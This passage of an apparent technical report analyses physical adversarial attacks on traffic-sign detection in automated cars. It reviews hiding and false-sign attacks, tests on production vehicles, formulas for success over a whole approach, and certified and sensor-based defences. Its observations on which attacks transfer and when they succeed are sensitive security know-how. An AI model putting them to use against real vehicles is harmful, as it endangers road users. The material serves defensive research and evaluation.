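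This confirms that speed helps the attacker and shows that an attack can succeed at 25 mph even against a more lenient rule than Apollo's. However, the outdoor test suggests that the simulation may overstate the danger. The real camera found the sign reliably between 20 m and 12 m, a distance a car covers in about 14 frames at 40 km/h and 20 frames per second. Three detections in those frames would have started the stop in time.

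*WIP*, a 2024 paper by Li, Dai and Xiong, tested YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 on recorded CARLA drives, so the detections did not affect how the car drove. The videos showed approaches to STOP signs at 30 mph, starting 50 m away. YOLOv5 had missed a sign with the RP2 pattern in close-up still images, but in the videos both detectors found patterned and plain signs about equally well between 25 and 5 m, usually with a confidence of about 0.8. This agrees with the finding that older attacks fail before the braking point.

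Li, Dai and Xiong also considered a distance of 36 m, roughly what a human driver needs to react and stop from 30 mph. YOLOv5 failed to detect the STOP sign in time at that distance. An automated car can still stop if it detects the sign later, but a driver supervising it may become alarmed or take over before it starts to brake.

*Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a failure at a much higher speed, in a simulated car that drove at 85 km/h and braked when it detected a STOP sign with enough confidence. The car stopped at the intended position for a plain sign but drove past an attacked one. Even braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 46 m to stop from that speed, so the detector must find the sign while it is only 27 pixels wide on the example camera. The test therefore illustrates the risk on a fast road, where STOP signs are rare.

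### False signs have to last too

An appearing attack must also get past the tracker's first rule. For example, the simulated car stopped for the DiffSign poster but not for the older one, which worked only at short range. Ma and colleagues tried another older false sign, which had fooled eight detectors in an average of 46% of digital scenes, but it didn't make the car stop in any of ten runs either.

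Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues tested persistence more directly in *Dynamic Deception* (2026). They altered a picture of a red flower so that a detector would take it for a STOP sign, and put it on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians. SimLingo, a driving program based on a language model, drove the car. It was the only one of the 27 programs available to the team that reliably stopped for a real STOP sign and drove on when there was none.

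One pedestrian with the picture never made the car stop in ten runs. Two pedestrians, each wearing half of it, also failed to stop it when they stood still. When they walked alongside the car and stayed in view, it stopped in five of ten runs. SimLingo reported a STOP sign about 26 times per run with the standing pair and 22 with the walking pair, so the number of false detections does not explain the difference. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that the walking pair kept the sign in view long enough to slow the car before it reached the junction, which made a full stop more likely.

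The pattern itself may have contributed little. The car stopped in three of ten runs when the walking pair wore the unaltered flower, and in one when they wore plain shirts. With so few runs, the difference between three stops and five could easily be due to chance.

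## Tests on cars on sale

The simulations used open detectors and assumed settings for the tracker and brakes. Carmakers do not publish their own detectors or settings, so a few teams have driven production cars past altered signs and checked what the cars reported. In the broadest of these tests, two of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack worked. An older test used only one car, and about 40% of the signs fooled it.

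### Four cars and 30 combinations

Wang and colleagues presented their study of commercial systems at NDSS, a computer security conference, in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the makers, they call the cars C1 to C4 and reveal only that they are four of these five models: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognises only STOP signs, C3 and C4 only speed limit signs, and C2 both.

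The team rebuilt the three hiding attacks RP2, SIB and FTE because the original researchers had not released their code. The team did not know which detectors the cars used, so they made each pattern twice, once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN, and relied on the patterns transferring to the cars' detectors. Three attacks, two source models and five pairs of car and sign give 30 combinations. The team ran each combination three times, and also ran each pair three times with a plain sign.

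The tests took place on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. The car started about 50 m from the sign, too far away to detect even a plain one, and approached at 5 mph, the highest speed allowed there. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a STOP sign or while passing a 25 mph sign. The criterion for the speed limit was later because all three cars that read speed limits display a new limit only when they are halfway past the sign.

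| Car | Sign | Plain sign displayed | Patterns that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | STOP | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | STOP | 3 of 3 runs | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 |

The two successful patterns were RP2 made on Faster R-CNN and SIB made on YOLOv5. Each hid the STOP sign from C2 in all three runs, so attacks succeeded in 6 of 90 runs, or 6.67%. Neither attack worked on C2 when the team made it on the other source model. Wang and colleagues suggest that C2's maker may have tuned its software differently for different signs, which could explain why the car was vulnerable only on STOP signs. They reported the weakness to the maker.

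Neither ordinary misses nor small size can explain the two successes. C2 displayed the plain STOP sign every time. The patterns also had to keep working until the car reached the sign, and at 5 m a STOP sign is about 249 pixels wide on the example camera.

Three runs per combination leave a wide margin of error. An attack that succeeded in all three could have a true success rate as low as 37%, and one that failed in all three could have a rate as high as 63%. The evidence on speed limits is firmer because the attacks failed in all 54 runs. If every pattern had the same chance of success on every car, that chance would probably be no more than about 5%.

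Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted all sales of the five possible brands, although they tested only four. They also assumed that all of a brand's models use similar software, so the true share may well be smaller.

### Frames and whole approaches

The attacks had much higher success rates in the original papers. Wang and colleagues give averages of 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE on detectors other than the ones the attacks were built on. The average of the three is 51.6%, almost eight times the rate on the cars.

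However, the original papers counted results by frame, while the car tests counted them by whole approach. The value of a few detections during an approach depends on how long the car keeps them in memory.

### A sign remembered for a minute

Wang and colleagues tested the cars' memory directly. With the car standing still, they showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been. If the car had stored a STOP sign, it would keep displaying the sign until it passed that place. If it had stored a speed limit, it would start displaying the limit there.

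C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every trial, even a minute after seeing it for only one second. C1 never did, even after 20 seconds. Ordinary tracking would not last this long, since trackers typically drop an undetected object within three seconds.

These three cars therefore use spatial memorization, which keeps a sign's type and position in memory until the car has passed it. This suits traffic signs because a driver has to obey a STOP sign on reaching it and a new speed limit only from the sign onwards. The cars stood still while the sign was hidden, so the test does not show how well the memorization works through a turn or a long drive.

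With this memory, weak detection of distant signs matters less, as long as the car detects the sign once while it still has room to brake. A hiding attack has to prevent every such detection, while an appearing attack has to cause only one false detection.

### Two formulas

Wang and colleagues turned this difference into two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. Let t be the shortest time for which a car must detect a sign in order to remember it. At speed v, the car covers a distance vt in that time. If it can detect a plain sign from distance d, the approach contains

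m = d/(vt)

memory intervals. Let f₁ to f_m be the attack's success rates in these intervals, and assume that the intervals are independent of each other. A hiding attack has to succeed in all of them, so its chance of success over the whole approach is the product

SysHA = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m.

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every interval. The chance of failure in one interval is 1 − f, so

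SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_m).

If an attack succeeds 50% of the time in each of five intervals, SysHA is 0.5⁵ = 3.1% and SysAA is 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9%. With two intervals, they are 25% and 75%. Wang and colleagues consider two to five intervals realistic, because a sign is usually in view for at least two to five seconds and one second is enough for the car to store it in memory. The gap between the two measures is widest at a 50% success rate. At 90% over five intervals, SysHA is 59% and SysAA is almost 100%.

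Researchers usually measure success in distance bands that do not match the memory intervals. If they divide the approach into n equal bands, each band contains m/n intervals, so its success rate has to count m/n times in the product:

SysHA = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × f_n^(m/n).

SysAA changes in the same way, with 1 − f in place of f and the product subtracted from 1.

### RP2 at each distance

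The next table applies the hiding formula to RP2 on YOLOv2, the detector RP2 was designed to attack. The rates for the patterned sign match those from the 2023 road footage discussed earlier, so the plain sign in that footage can serve as a baseline. The last three rows are this report's own calculations, and the products assume one memory interval per band, which corresponds to a memory time of about 0.45 s at 25 mph.

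| Distance | RP2 sign missed (%) | Plain sign missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100 | 100 |
| 20–25 m | 99.9 | 100 |
| 15–20 m | 65.4 | 68.7 |
| 10–15 m | 23.8 | 28.7 |
| 5–10 m | 10.0 | 0 |
| under 5 m | 41.8 | 0 |
| Average of all bands | 56.8 | 49.6 |
| Product of all bands | 0.65 | 0 |
| Product of the bands beyond 10 m | 16 | 20 |

RP2 hides the sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 0.65% of whole approaches. Wang and colleagues get 6.6% by averaging over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and memory times from 0.05 to 1 s. Their figure is higher because a longer memory time or a higher speed reduces the number of intervals.

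Ordinary misses also distort the product much less than the average. YOLOv2 misses even the plain sign beyond 20 m, so those bands raise RP2's average but barely change the product, because they multiply it by about 1.

However, SysHA counts a sign that the car first detects at 5 m as a failed attack. This makes sense for a display, but a car at 25 mph needs about 10 m to stop even if it brakes hard. If only the distance bands beyond 10 m count, the car misses the RP2 sign in 16% of approaches and the plain sign in 20%. The pattern therefore adds no danger at that speed, and all of the danger comes from YOLOv2's poor detection of distant signs.

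### Hiding against appearing

Wang and colleagues calculated both measures for several attacks on STOP sign detection. The transfer figures in the table are averages over six detectors that were not used to build the attacks.

| Attack | Average success per frame | Success over an approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, hiding, white-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, hiding, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, hiding, white-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
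| SIB, appearing, white-box | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| SIB, hiding, transfer | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| SIB, appearing, transfer | 31.7% | 64.2% |

SIB's white-box hiding attack looks three times as effective as its appearing attack when measured per frame, but the appearing attack is about twice as effective over a whole approach. A false sign can be certain to appear on the display even if it fools the detector only at close range, whereas a hiding pattern usually fails if it works poorly over one range of distances. FTE, for example, hid the sign in only 3.1% of frames at 15–20 m.

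SIB's high hiding score may depend on the particular print. At 15–20 m, YOLOv3 missed the rebuilt SIB sign in 99.2% of frames in this study, but it missed the original version in only 10% of frames in the 2023 footage. If the 2023 rate were used for that distance, SIB's chance of hiding the sign over a whole approach would be far lower.

Wang and colleagues also used SysAA to reassess the nested posters described earlier. Nesting raised one poster's average success per frame from 67.6% to 82.8%, but raised its SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%. They conclude that nesting adds almost nothing when a car stores detected signs in memory.

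That is fair for a display, but a longer range can determine whether a false sign makes the car brake, as it did in the DiffSign simulation. At 15–20 m, nesting raised the success rate from 66.9% to 88.3%.

### Does memory explain the low success rate?

The three hiding attacks had an average success rate of 39.1% per frame and 12.6% over an approach when Wang and colleagues tested them on the six unseen detectors. The second figure is much closer to the 6.67% they found in the cars. They suggest that spatial memorization may be a major reason the attacks did so poorly on the cars.

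The differences between the cars do not fit this explanation well. C1 resisted all six patterns without a lasting memory, while C2, the only car that the attacks fooled, had one. C1 must have resisted for some other reason, perhaps because its network was trained on different images than the source models were. Two cars are too few to show that memory gives no protection, but in these tests it was neither necessary nor sufficient for resisting the attacks.

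The team's scoring may also have helped C1. If an attack counted as failed whenever the display showed the STOP sign before the car passed it, one good detection was enough to defeat a pattern, whether or not the car had memory.

Speed is a bigger problem for the comparison. The 12.6% figure assumes speeds of 25 to 35 mph, but the cars drove at 5 mph. A 50 m approach takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph, or 22 one-second memory intervals, but only 3.2 seconds at 35 mph. If a pattern hides the sign in 80% of intervals, the sign stays hidden for the whole approach 0.7% of the time at 5 mph but 49% of the time at 35 mph. So a pattern that failed every test on the car park roof could still be dangerous on a road.

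For the same reason, the two successes on C2 are more worrying than the overall rate suggests. Both patterns hid the sign in all three approaches. To hide it in even half of all approaches, a pattern would need about a 97% chance of success in each of 22 independent intervals.

The formulas also treat the intervals as independent, although misses tend to come in clusters. Suppose a pattern hides the sign for the entire approach on half of all days and never on the others. It succeeds in 50% of intervals, but it also hides the sign for the whole approach 50% of the time, while the formula gives 3.1%. An appearing attack with the same all-or-nothing behaviour would succeed in 50% of approaches, while the formula gives 96.9%. The real difference in success rate between hiding and appearing attacks is therefore probably smaller than the formulas give.

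Another difficulty is that f is measured as a share of frames but used as the chance of hiding the sign for a whole interval. A pattern that hides a random half of the frames will almost always work if the car must detect the sign in 20 frames in a row to remember it, but will almost always fail if one frame is enough. Wang and colleagues found only that one second was long enough, so the shortest time that works and the number of missed frames the car tolerates within it remain unknown.

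Their memory test could be adapted to measure the missing rates. A team could show a patterned sign to a stationary car for one second at a known distance, hide it, then drive past and check whether the car had remembered it. Repeating this at several distances would show at which distances the pattern works on closed software. The same test with a plain sign would show how far away the car can detect a sign, which the published results do not report.

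### Fooling a real car

A much earlier test had a higher success rate, but it started with a far larger pool of patterns. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, which supplies electronics to carmakers, altered speed limit signs so that a car would read a different limit. They drove a production car around a test track in the Negev desert in Israel at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the car, and those signs fooled it on almost every lap.

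The team had no access to the car's software and at first expected fewer than 5% of their patterns to transfer to it. They therefore screened about 1,500 candidates before printing any:

1. They made the altered signs on their own classifiers and showed them on a television screen.
2. They photographed the screen from different angles at distances of 7 to 15 m.
3. A different classifier, standing in for the car's, tried to read the photographs.
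4. They scored each candidate by how often the second classifier misread it, counting only views in which that classifier read the unaltered sign correctly.

About 100 candidates scored above 0.9, and the team chose the final signs from these by hand. The 40% success rate therefore applies to patterns that had already fooled a second network in a physical test. Wang and colleagues tried only six patterns on each pair of car and sign, so an attacker who could screen hundreds might do better than 6.67%. However, the 2019 car was also older, the goal was different, and both source classifiers had learned to read only speed limits.

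The two teams also defined success differently. Morgulis and colleagues observed four reactions:

| Reaction of the car | How Morgulis and colleagues counted it |
|---|---|
| Reported the correct limit | Failure |
| Reported the limit chosen by the attacker | Success |
| Reported nothing | Failure |
| Sign recognition froze for about a minute | Success |

Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the system reported no sign, because ignoring an altered sign is a reasonable way to handle it. Wang and colleagues would have counted this as a successful hiding attack, since the driver does not get the correct limit. By Wang's definition, the 2019 success rate would be at least 40%. Morgulis and colleagues could see only the system's final output, so they could not find out why it froze.

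The screening favoured patterns that work on large images of a sign. At 7 to 15 m, a 0.75 m sign is 178 to 83 pixels wide on the example camera. The car's output did not show how far away the car was when it first misread a sign, so the test provides no evidence that these patterns work on small, distant signs. It does show that an attack can transfer to a production car at ordinary town speeds.

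### Other single-car tests

Jia and colleagues tested FTE on a new car that recognised only speed limits. The car displayed the limit after passing an ordinary 40 km/h sign, but not after passing one with the hiding pattern. A second pattern, designed to make the car misread the sign, had the same result. Because the car displayed a limit only after passing the sign, each pattern probably had to work throughout the approach.

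Wang and colleagues' rebuilt FTE failed in all 30 runs on their four cars. They take this as a sign that the earlier result does not generalise to other cars, which is plausible. But the rebuilt patterns may also have been weaker than the originals, and the two teams used different speed limit signs. Wang and colleagues also say that earlier teams tried each attack on a car only once. This fits Jia and colleagues' account, but Morgulis and colleagues drove several laps.

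DiffSign's 97% success rate on two production cars fits the prediction that memory makes false signs more effective, although the patterns, and possibly the cars, differed from those in the hiding tests. A remembered sign could have made one success look like several, so Ma and colleagues moved the car away after each run and made sure its memory was clear before the next.

Ma and colleagues also argue that memory could raise DiffSign's success rate with a false STOP sign at night from 47.8% per frame to 100% over an approach. The formula gives 96% for five independent intervals at 47.8% each. But they did not test either car at night or with a false STOP sign.

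## Defences and how they fare on small objects

A car that remembers signs is harder to fool with a pattern that hides a sign, but easier to fool with a false sign. Other defences also work against some attacks and not others, and most protect large objects better than small ones. Certified defences come with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed on a given image. Even these could guarantee detection of only about a tenth of the objects in a set of street images when the patch was on the object itself.

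### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training attacks the detector throughout its training, so that it learns to give correct answers on altered images. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, write the goal as

min_θ max_x̄ L(f_θ(x̄), y, b).

Here f_θ is the detector with weights θ, x̄ is an altered training image, and the loss L measures how far the output is from the correct classes y and boxes b. The attack searches for the alteration that raises the loss most, and training searches for weights that keep the loss low anyway. Each round has five steps:

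1. The software changes every pixel of a training image by a small random amount, within a limit ε.
2. It takes one further step in the direction that most increases the classification error, staying within ε.
3. From the same starting point, it takes one step that most increases the error in the boxes' positions.
4. It keeps whichever of the two attacked images has the higher total loss.
5. It adjusts the detector's weights to reduce the loss on that image.

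Zhang and Wang attack the two kinds of error separately because the changes that increase one often differ from those that increase the other. In a single attack on both, these changes could partly cancel out.

The main drawback of this method is lower accuracy on ordinary images. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) puts the drop in clean AP at about 26% on PASCAL VOC and more than 10% on COCO.

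In the results by Li and colleagues described earlier, adversarial training reduced Faster R-CNN's clean AP by 38% on small objects and 23% on large ones, and it raised AP under attack far less on small objects. If a point of AP counts the same on clean and attacked images, the training is worthwhile for large objects once about 35% of images are under attack, but for small objects only above about 62%. Hardly any of the signs a car passes will carry an adversarial pattern, so the training is likely to make detection of distant signs worse overall.

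Li and colleagues measured those gains under white-box attacks that slightly altered the whole image, whereas a printed pattern makes large changes to a small part of it. Training against one kind of attack does not necessarily help against the other.

### Finding and removing the patch

Another approach is to find the patch, blank it out and run the detector on what remains. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) list several versions in *ObjectSeeker*. In one, Chiang and colleagues trained a network to locate and remove adversarial pixels. In another, Ji and colleagues added patches to the training images and taught the detector to report them.

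Removal can work when a sticker covers a quarter of a STOP sign, because the rest still shows a red octagon. When a poster covers the whole face, as in some RP2 and SIB tests, removing the pattern also removes the sign, which is the aim of a hiding attack. It would be safer to treat a detected patch as a warning and slow down. Removal works against a false sign, because the whole poster is the attack.

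Erasing a sticker from the image is less precise when the sign is far away. Suppose a square sticker covers the middle quarter of a square sign, and the software erases an extra two pixels on every side to be safe. On a sign 120 pixels wide, it erases 28% of the face. On a sign 12 pixels wide, the sticker is 6 pixels wide, and the software erases 10 × 10 of the 144 pixels, or 69%. The software must also find the sticker first, and the sticker is smaller than the sign.

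These methods have a poor record against attackers who know about them. According to Xiang and Mittal, the first two patch defences for image classifiers, Digital Watermark and Local Gradient Smoothing, were vulnerable to such attackers. Xiang and colleagues warn that the removal methods for detectors have no guarantee against these attackers either.

### Checking the detector against a separate predictor

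DetectorGuard adds a second network that is less accurate than the detector but harder to mislead with a patch. The two work together as follows:

1. An ordinary detector draws its boxes.
2. The second network scores overlapping squares of 33 × 33 pixels, spaced 8 pixels apart, for signs of an object. A patch can affect only the squares that it touches.
3. The software sets negative scores to zero. A patched square can then fail to support an object, but cannot cancel the support from its neighbours.
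4. It adds up the scores over larger windows and marks the places where the total is high.
5. It erases the marks inside every box from the detector. If a cluster of marks remains, something is there that the detector missed, and the system raises an alert.

If the detector reports a box and the second network finds nothing there, DetectorGuard keeps the box. The second network's misses therefore cause no errors on clean images, and DetectorGuard lowered AP by less than 0.01 on KITTI, a set of street images recorded from a car.

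The false alerts are more of a problem. With YOLOv4 as the detector, 1.7% of clean KITTI images triggered one. At 20 frames per second, that averages one alert every three seconds, though they would probably come in clusters. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a car could return control to the driver after an alert, but this would be impractical at that rate and impossible in a driverless taxi.

Trusting the detector's boxes also leaves the system open to false signs. Xiang and Mittal propose adding a classifier to recheck each box, but they accept a wrong label when the patch fills most of the box because, they argue, a patch has no correct label. This exception covers a poster that imitates a STOP sign.

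### Masking half the image at a time

ObjectSeeker needs no second network. It runs the same detector many times, each time with part of the image hidden:

1. The software draws 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones across the image.
2. For each line, it makes one copy with everything on one side blacked out and another with everything on the other side blacked out, 120 copies in all.
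3. It runs the detector on the original and on every copy.
4. It discards a box from a masked copy if a box of the same class from the original covers more than 60% of it, since both probably show the same object.
5. It merges the remaining masked boxes that overlap heavily and adds them to the original ones.

If a patch hides a sign from the detector in the original image, some copies black out the whole patch and leave part of the sign visible. The detector can find the sign in those copies, and the new box is kept because no box from the original removes it. The software needs no information about the patch's size, shape or position. *PatchCleanser* (2022), an earlier certified defence for image classifiers, also uses masks but needs information about the patch's size.

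An attacker who knows the method might try to add a decoy box that makes the software discard the correct box as a duplicate. The proof rules this out with a condition on the masked box b_m and the true box b:

(0.6·|b_m| − |b_m outside b|) / |b| > T,

where the bars denote area and T is the share of the object that the final box must cover. With T = 0, the condition holds when less than 60% of the masked box lies outside the sign. A decoy has to cover more than 60% of the masked box to remove it, so it must overlap the sign too, and the output still contains a box on the sign.

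To certify an object, the researchers check that every possible patch position has at least one mask that meets this condition. Certified recall is the share of all real objects that pass this check. The table gives Xiang and colleagues' results for both defences, using the detector YOLOR and a square patch covering 1% of the image.

| Images | Position of the patch | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker |
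|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Far from the object | 24.2% | 82.3% |
| KITTI | Close to it | 8.3% | 48.9% |
| KITTI | On it | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| COCO | Far from the object | 13.7% | 41.5% |
| COCO | Close to it | 8.0% | 28.8% |
| COCO | On it | 3.0% | 15.5% |

ObjectSeeker does better than DetectorGuard in every row, and its guarantee includes the correct class, which DetectorGuard's does not. Its clean AP on KITTI fell only from 0.932 to 0.929. But most attacks on road signs put the pattern on the sign, so the relevant figures are the low ones for patches on the object. The KITTI tests covered only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, not signs.

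These guarantees use a looser standard than ordinary detection. With T = 0, a box counts if it touches any part of the object, even if the box covers most of the image. That is why 82.3% of KITTI objects could pass although the detector was set to find only 80% by the usual standard. Xiang and colleagues suggest that T = 0 may be enough for recognising traffic signs. That may be true for a STOP sign, but a car that judges distance from the height of the box could misjudge how far away the sign is.

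### Why small objects get few guarantees

Xiang and Mittal tested DetectorGuard against a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, which covers 0.6% of a 416 × 416 image. They resized the KITTI images to 224 × 740 pixels, where the patch covers about the same share, and 44.6% of the objects were smaller than the patch. The attacker can place the patch anywhere, so it can cover many of these objects completely. A detector cannot find an object that is entirely hidden, so no proof can guarantee its detection.

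A patch with a fixed number of pixels is a poor model of a sticker on a distant sign, because a real sticker shrinks with the sign. If the example camera's frame is 1,080 pixels tall, a square patch covering 1% of the frame is 144 pixels wide, as wide as a 0.75 m STOP sign less than 9 m away. A printed patch would have to be 8.7 m across to look that large at 100 m. A sticker that covers a fifth of the sign's face does so at any distance, but it fills about 500 pixels at 25 m and about 30 at 100 m. The published figures therefore understate how well these defences could do against a sticker on a distant sign.

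A smaller patch helps less than this suggests, however. When Xiang and Mittal reduced the patch to 8 × 8 pixels, a sixteenth of the area, certified recall on PASCAL VOC rose by only 2.8 percentage points for patches on the object and 2.0 points for patches close to it. (They assumed a detector that made no errors on clean images.)

One reason is the size of the squares that the second network examines. A patch p pixels wide can affect up to

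⌈(p + 33 − 1)/8⌉

squares in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. For an 8-pixel patch this is 5, or 25 squares in total. A sign 12 pixels wide appears in only 25 to 36 squares, so even a small sticker can corrupt most of the evidence for it.

The spacing of ObjectSeeker's lines causes a similar problem. In a frame of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, the vertical lines are about 62 pixels apart and the horizontal ones about 35. In just over half of all possible positions, no line crosses a 12-pixel sign. Every mask then hides either the whole sign or none of it, so any mask that covers a sticker on the sign also hides the sign, and the defence cannot give a guarantee, however small the sticker is.

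Putting a line through every 12-pixel sign would require about 500 masked copies of each frame instead of 120. YOLOv10s needed 10 milliseconds for one large image in Becker and colleagues' tests, so at that speed each frame would take five seconds on one graphics card. Xiang and colleagues found little benefit from using more than 30 lines, but they tested this on everyday photographs, where most objects are larger than distant signs.

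Even when a line crosses the sign, the detector has to recognise what is left. Half of a 12-pixel sign is 6 pixels wide, about the size below which Becker and colleagues' detectors found almost nothing. The masked copies also have a stricter confidence threshold, at least 0.8 in the KITTI tests, and distant signs often score lower. Small errors in the box's position also matter more on small signs. If the box for the visible half of a 12-pixel sign is four pixels too far out, 67% of it lies outside the sign and the proof fails, compared with 7% outside for the same error on a 120-pixel sign.

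The results fit this explanation. Xiang and colleagues grouped PASCAL VOC objects by size and found higher certified recall for larger ones. The effect was strongest when the patch was on the object. Xiang and Mittal found the same pattern across classes.

Xiang and Mittal argue that this matters less in practice, because missing a large, nearby object is much more serious than missing a small, distant one. This is true of a pedestrian in front of the car or a STOP sign on a slow street, but not of a sign at roadworks on a fast road, which is still tiny in the image when the car has to start braking.

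Speeding up the defence makes the problem worse. Xiang and colleagues cut ObjectSeeker's processing time to 40 milliseconds per image by using eight graphics cards, 10 lines in each direction instead of 30, and images 640 pixels wide. Reducing the width from 1,280 to 640 pixels hardly affected certified recall on PASCAL VOC (58.8% against 58.4%). On the example camera, however, a STOP sign 100 m away is only 4 pixels wide in a 640-pixel frame.

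### What the proofs leave out

The proofs cover every attacker who stays within their assumptions, including one who knows exactly how the defence works. But they assume a single patch, and some attacks hid real STOP signs from detectors using stickers in several places. Xiang and colleagues extended ObjectSeeker to two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, by combining masks in pairs. On 200 PASCAL VOC images, certified recall was 51.7% with both patches far from the object but 5.1% with patches on it. Xiang and colleagues checked only a small sample of the possible pairs of positions, so these figures are not full guarantees.

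The rules also exclude a patch that covers the whole object, so the certificates offer no protection against a poster over the entire face of a stop sign. In the proof, the attacker can give the patched pixels any colour, so such a poster counts as complete concealment, even if people can still read the word STOP on it. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the limits of printing and lighting makes their certificates too pessimistic for physical attacks.

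They also do not cover false signs. ObjectSeeker may make appearing attacks easier, because one confident false box in any of the 121 passes can reach the output.

### Agreement across frames and cameras

An adversarial pattern that works in one frame may fail in the next, or in a camera with a different lens. *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2025) describes a defence that uses two cameras, one with a 50° view and one with a 25° view, and several frames. The system reduces the number of colours in one view and smooths the other to remove fine adversarial detail. It then keeps the prediction from whichever view is less uncertain and takes a weighted vote over five or seven frames, giving more weight to sharp, high-contrast frames in which little of the sign is hidden.

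The full system reduced the attack success rate from 37.4% to 18.2%. Adding the second view lowered it by 3.7 percentage points and voting by 5.4. However, most of the disturbances were natural ones such as rain, dirt and glare, and the success rate includes every wrong answer on a disturbed image, even ordinary errors. Only 15 tests used physically recaptured images. An attack designed for this defence raised the success rate to 26.4%, undoing more than 40% of the reduction.

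In what Joshi and colleagues call cross-view validation, the system accepts the prediction of the less uncertain camera, even when the two cameras disagree. It measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p·log₂ p, where p is the probability of each class. Suppose one view gives 60% for a STOP sign and 40% for a speed limit, while the other gives 5% and 95%. Their entropies are 0.97 and 0.29 bits, so the system accepts the speed limit. An attack that makes one camera confident in the wrong class can therefore override a camera that favours the right class with less confidence.

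Two lenses could still be a good defence against hiding, because they show the same sign at two sizes at once. With equal sensors, a sign appears 2.1 times as wide through the 25° lens as through the 50° lens, so a sign 24 m away looks as large in the narrow view as one 11 m away does in the wide view. The SysAdv pattern worked well on YOLOv5 at 20–25 m but hardly at all at 10–15 m, so a car that accepted a detection from either lens would probably have found the sign. An attacker could optimise one pattern for both sizes, but the earlier tests suggest that this is hard to do well.

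Voting is less useful against hiding attacks. If frames are independent, a majority vote over five frames cuts the success rate of an attack that works in 30% of frames to 16%, but raises the rate of one that works in 70% of frames to 84%. Voting can also hide a small, distant sign without any attack, because a sign that the detector finds in 30% of frames passes only 16% of votes.

### Maps and other sensors

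Maps, lidar and radar do not rely on the camera recognising a sign's face, so a printed pattern has no direct effect on them, but each can correct only certain errors.

| Check | Hidden sign | False sign | Temporary sign | Changed lamp colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several frames | Helps if the pattern fails often enough | Blocks brief detections | Accepts it after a delay | Blocks brief errors but delays real changes |
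| Two lenses | Helps if either view is enough | Helps if both must agree | Treats it like any other sign | Helps if one view reads the lamp correctly |
| Map | Supplies permanent signs | Shows that the sign is not on record | Has no record of it | Gives the lamp's position, not its colour |
| Lidar or radar | Can detect the board, but not read it | Can expose a projection, but not a printed poster | Can detect the board, but not read it | No help |

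A map is the strongest defence against hiding a permanent STOP sign, since the car can stop at the recorded position whatever the camera detects. It is much less useful against false signs, because a car that ignored every sign not on the map would also ignore real ones at roadworks. Under the European speed assistance rules, the car does the opposite and relies on the roadside sign. The system by Joshi and colleagues cannot make up for signs missing from the map with cameras alone, because its AP was only 0.38 on temporary construction signs of types absent from its training.

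To check traffic lights, the research car that Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues tested used a map and compared several lights for the same lane. Comparing the lights is the stronger check, because an attacker has to change all of them. A map fails if the car has the wrong position, as in the GPS attack described earlier.

Distance limits lidar too. Beams 0.1° apart are 17 cm apart at 100 m, so only about four beams across and four down hit a 0.75 m sign. That may be enough to confirm that a flat board is there, but probably not to tell an octagon from a circle.

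### Blocking false signs delays real ones

Any rule that requires more evidence before accepting a sign applies to real signs as well as false ones. The table shows the average distance a car travels at 35 mph before it has enough consecutive detections, assuming 20 frames per second, independent frames and a constant detection rate.

| Detections required in a row | Real sign, found in 90% of frames | Real sign, found in 50% | False sign, reported in 30% |
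|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 m | 1.6 m | 2.6 m |
| 2 | 1.8 m | 4.7 m | 11 m |
| 4 | 4 m | 23 m | 137 m |
| 6 | 7 m | 99 m | 1.5 km |

Requiring four detections blocks most weak false signs, because the car passes them before the count is complete. It adds almost no delay for a clear sign nearby. For a distant sign that the detector finds in half the frames, it uses up 23 m, nearly as much as the 28 m that the car needs for a hard stop. It also does little against a strong poster, because the car accepts a false sign that the detector reports in 90% of frames as quickly as a real one.

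The same choice arises with two cameras. Suppose each finds a real sign 80% of the time and reports a false one 30% of the time, independently of the other. If both must agree, the car accepts the real sign 64% of the time and the false one 9%. If either is enough, the figures are 96% and 51%. Better detection of small objects eases this conflict, because a car that reliably finds distant signs has time to wait for more evidence.

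The software can also apply different rules to different errors. Joshi and colleagues report that voting adds a delay of 167 to 233 milliseconds, and they list traffic lights that change as a weakness. At 35 mph, a car travels up to 3.6 m further during that delay when a light turns red, but only waits a moment longer when it turns green. The software could therefore accept red after one or two frames and require ten for green. This would stop a false green that flickers, but not one that stays steady for half a second.

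## Testing and regulating perception at range

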